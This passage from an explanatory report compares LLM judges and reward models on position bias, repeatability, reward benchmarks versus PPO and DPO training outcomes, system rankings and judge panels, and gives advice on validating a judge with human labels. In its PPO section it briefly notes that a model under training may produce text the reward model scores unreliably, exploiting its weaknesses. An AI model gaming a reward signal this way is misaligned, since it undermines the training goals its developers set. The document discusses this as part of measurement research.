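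A kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench therefore partly reflects how a judge handles ties, and this affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 is sixth by accuracy but 13th by kappa. Correcting for chance is still good advice, but accuracy and kappa are comparable only if researchers calculate them on the same pairs.

### Repeatable verdicts that favour one position

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges evaluate the same items three to five times. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. They also had the strongest position biases of all 21 judges, at 0.192 and 0.125, so choosing a judge by repeatability alone would have favored the two most position-biased ones.

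The exact size of the biases is doubtful. Qwen's bias of 0.192 means it chose one position about 69% of the time, but swapping the responses changed its verdict on only 18.9% of pairs. On the other 81.1%, it chose each position once, so without ties it could have chosen one position at most 59.5% of the time. Either Qwen called many ties or the published figure is about twice what the definition gives.

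Swapping the order of the responses changed, on average, 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%. Testing for order bias only on easy questions may therefore miss bias that appears on harder ones.

### Choosing a response and training a model

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model is for choosing among responses. An open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models selected the response it rated highest, and the researchers scored the selections. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their selections.

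This is strong evidence, although the set-up favoured a high correlation because the reward models ranged from very weak to very strong. The researchers also tried generating responses with better models, but so many were correct that choosing among them made little difference. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to choosing among responses from a fairly weak model.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that repeatedly generates responses and adjusts the model towards those with high rewards. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

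| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Score of picks from 16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built the same way but deliberately made bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

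Among the nine in the first row, the benchmark score doesn't help a developer predict the result of training. The correlation is about −0.26, and all nine trained models finished within 1.2 points of each other. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models, but the three with the highest scores, built from Llama, produced hardly any improvement. Weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point didn't close the gap.

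The two uses require different things of a reward model. To pick from 16 responses, it only has to rank a good one first, and the model that wrote them doesn't change. During PPO, the model keeps changing in response to the rewards and may start to write text that the reward model scores unreliably. A reward model built from the same model as the one being trained, and trained on similar prompts, is more likely to have learned from such text. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training. If good and bad responses get nearly equal scores, the model being trained gets little guidance even when the order is right.

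They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model. This takes more work than downloading the top-scoring one, but the PPO results support it.

### Training results measured by human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the trained models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each that a program can mark right or wrong. To find out which of its measures predict training results, they ran this experiment:

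1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each of nine reward models scored the responses. For each prompt, the researchers paired its favourite with one of the others.
3. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one given response to another.
4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies with each other and with three unmodified models, casting 12,190 votes.

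The unmodified Llama had a rating of 1178, and the trained copies ranged from 1172 to 1216. The best copy would beat the original in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

Accuracy on the individual human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers emphasised each reward model's weakest prompt categories, perhaps because training can exploit any weakness. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing chatbots had almost no correlation with the ratings, and its position on RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

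Nine reward models are too few for precise conclusions. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before naming the best. They also chose popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Score differences within such a narrow range may be mostly noise, so the negative correlation doesn't show that a low RewardBench score is a good sign.

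PPE also had an advantage in this test, because its votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena. It did less well in the PPO experiment. Malik and colleagues ran PPE on their 17 reward models. The three built from Llama matched 63.2% to 63.5% of the human votes, as many as any of the others, but were among the worst for training.

### Judges as selectors

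Language models that write out their verdicts can also choose among responses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built a benchmark called JETTS to measure how much they help. (This is a different team from the makers of RMB.) Ten open judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters worked on responses from up to eight models to maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. In the main test, the judge picks one of ten responses. One of the ten is the model's default response, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token. The score is:

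helpfulness = (score of the judge's picks − score of the default responses) / (score of the best possible picks − score of the default responses)

Suppose the default response is right on 60% of problems, and at least one of the ten responses is right on 80%. A judge whose picks are right on 63% gains 3 of the 20 possible percentage points, so its helpfulness is 0.15. A helpfulness of zero means the developer could have skipped the judge and used the default response.

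On JETTS, the best judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, scored 0.177, compared with 0.113 for the best reward model. Four of the ten judges scored below zero. Skywork-Critic 8B scored 0.039, although it was only four percentage points behind the 70B version on RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench does not show this gap because a judge can often choose between its responses by style, whereas in JETTS one model writes all ten responses.

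Small judges could help large models with instruction following but not with maths or code, and no judge reliably improved code. Written criticism was even less useful, and when models used it from six of the judges to revise their responses, the results were on average slightly worse than those from simpler methods. All the judges are from 2025 or earlier, so a stronger model might do much better, but a high RewardBench score would be weak evidence of that.

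### Ranking whole systems

Many developers use a judge only to decide which of several systems is best. Wrong verdicts have little effect on the ranking unless they favour one system. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons. A judge that agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever system they prefer, will choose A in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons. A bias that moved five percentage points of the verdicts from A to B would lower A's share to 49% and reverse the ranking.

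A judge can therefore be poor on single responses and good at ranking systems, or the reverse. *JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues, 2025) found such differences when it compared the system rankings of 48 judge set-ups with a human leaderboard, according to *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026). In PPE, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 65.3% of human votes with one set of instructions and put 27 of 190 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. With another set, it matched 67.3% and got only 11 pairs wrong.

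Han and Kim tested newer judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes comparing nine systems from 2025. The judges' rankings of the systems had a median Kendall's tau of 0.67. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, expecting the judges to rank the systems well despite disagreeing with many votes.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, out of 36 |
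|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

The kappas understate the judges' agreement with human votes because the researchers excluded human ties but let the judges declare ties, so every tie a judge declared counts as an error. When the judges named a winner, Gemini agreed with about 70% of the votes and Luna with about 54%. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model.

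The two larger Claude models agreed with the votes less than the smaller Haiku did. Lower agreement doesn't show that they judge worse, because they may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do. However, some of the disagreement depends on which company made the system being judged. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems even more strongly, although it comes from OpenAI.

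More verdicts did not fix these problems. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems in which voters had a clear favourite. For 22 pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Gemini were enough to identify the favourite reliably. With up to 100 verdicts, Opus still did not reliably identify the favourite in eight pairs, and Luna did not in 16.

### Replacing one judge with another

Developers often replace a judge when a newer or larger model comes out. In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested two such series: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. (They are not the team behind JudgmentBench.) Two models from other families served as references. These are the accuracies in per cent:

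| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (419 pairs) | 46.3 | 67.8 | GLM-5.1, 90.0 |
| PandaLM (894 pairs) | 77.9 | 76.9 | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) | 62.5 | 68.8 | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2 |
| Judge's Verdict (200 single answers) | 59.5 | 53.0 | GLM-5.1, 68.0 |

Much larger Qwen models were more accurate on two tests and slightly less accurate on the other two. The researchers also compared each judge with the next in its series on the three pairwise tests. After they corrected for making 18 comparisons, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B showed a reliable gain, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it, but neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 points, so the comparisons could have missed small improvements.

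Larger or newer judges were generally less biased on LLMBar. Swapping the order of the responses changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the four MiniMax models. Upgrading to the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, would not have reduced the bias, because it had the 14.7% rate.

Replacing the judge can also change a system's score when the system hasn't changed. If a developer switches judges between two versions of a product, the difference in scores reflects both changes. The developer can separate the two effects by having the new judge regrade the old version's responses.

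### Why panels add little

Three votes would raise accuracy from 80% to about 90% if they were independent, but a judge tends to be right every time on some items and wrong every time on others. Yang and colleagues describe this with an error correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 when all votes on an item are right or wrong together. In their model, the judge's chance of being right on each item follows a beta distribution. With an average accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.7, three votes raise accuracy only to 80.5%.

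On LLMBar, the correlation ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. Panels of five votes from Qwen3 1.7B were correct 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. The model that included ρ predicted the panels' accuracy to within about a point in most cases, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points.

Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. In Han and Kim's work, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the battles in which each named a winner. The figure would be 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Some of the excess must come from odd votes that any sensible judge would reject. But the majority vote of all five judges ranked the systems less accurately than Gemini or Haiku alone.

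Comparing two judges' conclusions can reveal a bad judge. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs of systems and matched the voters on seven of them. Requiring Haiku to reach the same conclusion reduced the 14 to eight, seven of them correct, and left the other 15 pairs undecided. Haiku and Gemini agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so combining them didn't improve accuracy. A team without human labels can't tell which of these situations it is in. Panels of judges may work better on tasks like RuVerBench's, where the leading judges' errors rarely overlapped.

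Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Qwen3 4B paired with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% on LLMBar, 24.3 points higher than before the debate, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The software replaced unreadable first verdicts with "A" and didn't record how often it did so. Some of the apparent gain from debate may therefore come from correcting formatting errors.

### What to measure on one's own data

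A team cannot tell from these results which judge to use for its own product, so it needs human labels for some of that product's outputs. The sample should come from the systems and kinds of request that the judge will assess, including difficult requests. People who know the required standard should label it without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two of them should independently label the same part of the sample, to show how much agreement the team can expect from a judge.

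The most useful measurement depends on what the team will do with the verdicts:

| Use of the judge | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing among responses | Quality of the judge's picks, compared with the default response and with random picks |
| Filtering | Share of bad items it accepts and share of good items it rejects |
| Ranking systems | Both error rates for each system separately, and the order that human labels give |
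| Training | Human assessment of the model after a short training run |

A few hundred labels can be enough to identify a bad judge. If a judge accepts 30 of 100 bad responses, the 95% interval for its true rate of accepting bad responses is about 21% to 39%. With 400 bad responses and the same acceptance rate, the interval would be about 25.5% to 34.5%. Bad responses may be rare in a random sample, so the team may have to search for more. It should not use the judge under test to find them, because the search would miss the bad responses that the judge accepts.

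Two judges should assess the same items, because only items that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If judge A alone is right on 18 of 200 items and judge B alone is right on 8, A's accuracy is five percentage points higher, but two equally good judges would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time.

A team that needs to compare two systems only once may be able to use human votes instead of an LLM judge. In Han and Kim's data, voters preferred one system by a clear margin in 23 pairs. For 15 of those pairs, 25 votes were enough to identify the preferred system reliably, and 50 were enough for another seven. An LLM judge becomes more attractive when a team has to repeat such comparisons every week.

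Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the responses, repeating each judgement at least three times, reporting a measure corrected for chance, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google similarly suggests checking repeatability, comparing the judge with human experts after correcting for chance, and running at least two models on the same output. Google adds that agreement between models can help reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. This is a reasonable warning system, but it will miss errors that the models share.

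The team should run these checks with the exact prompt, reasoning setting and output limit it will use in practice. Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how often the software fails to read a verdict and what it does then. If the team keeps its labelled items, it can repeat the checks whenever it changes the judge or the provider updates the model. It will also need to add new items as its product changes, since a judge that did well on earlier items may miss new kinds of mistakes.
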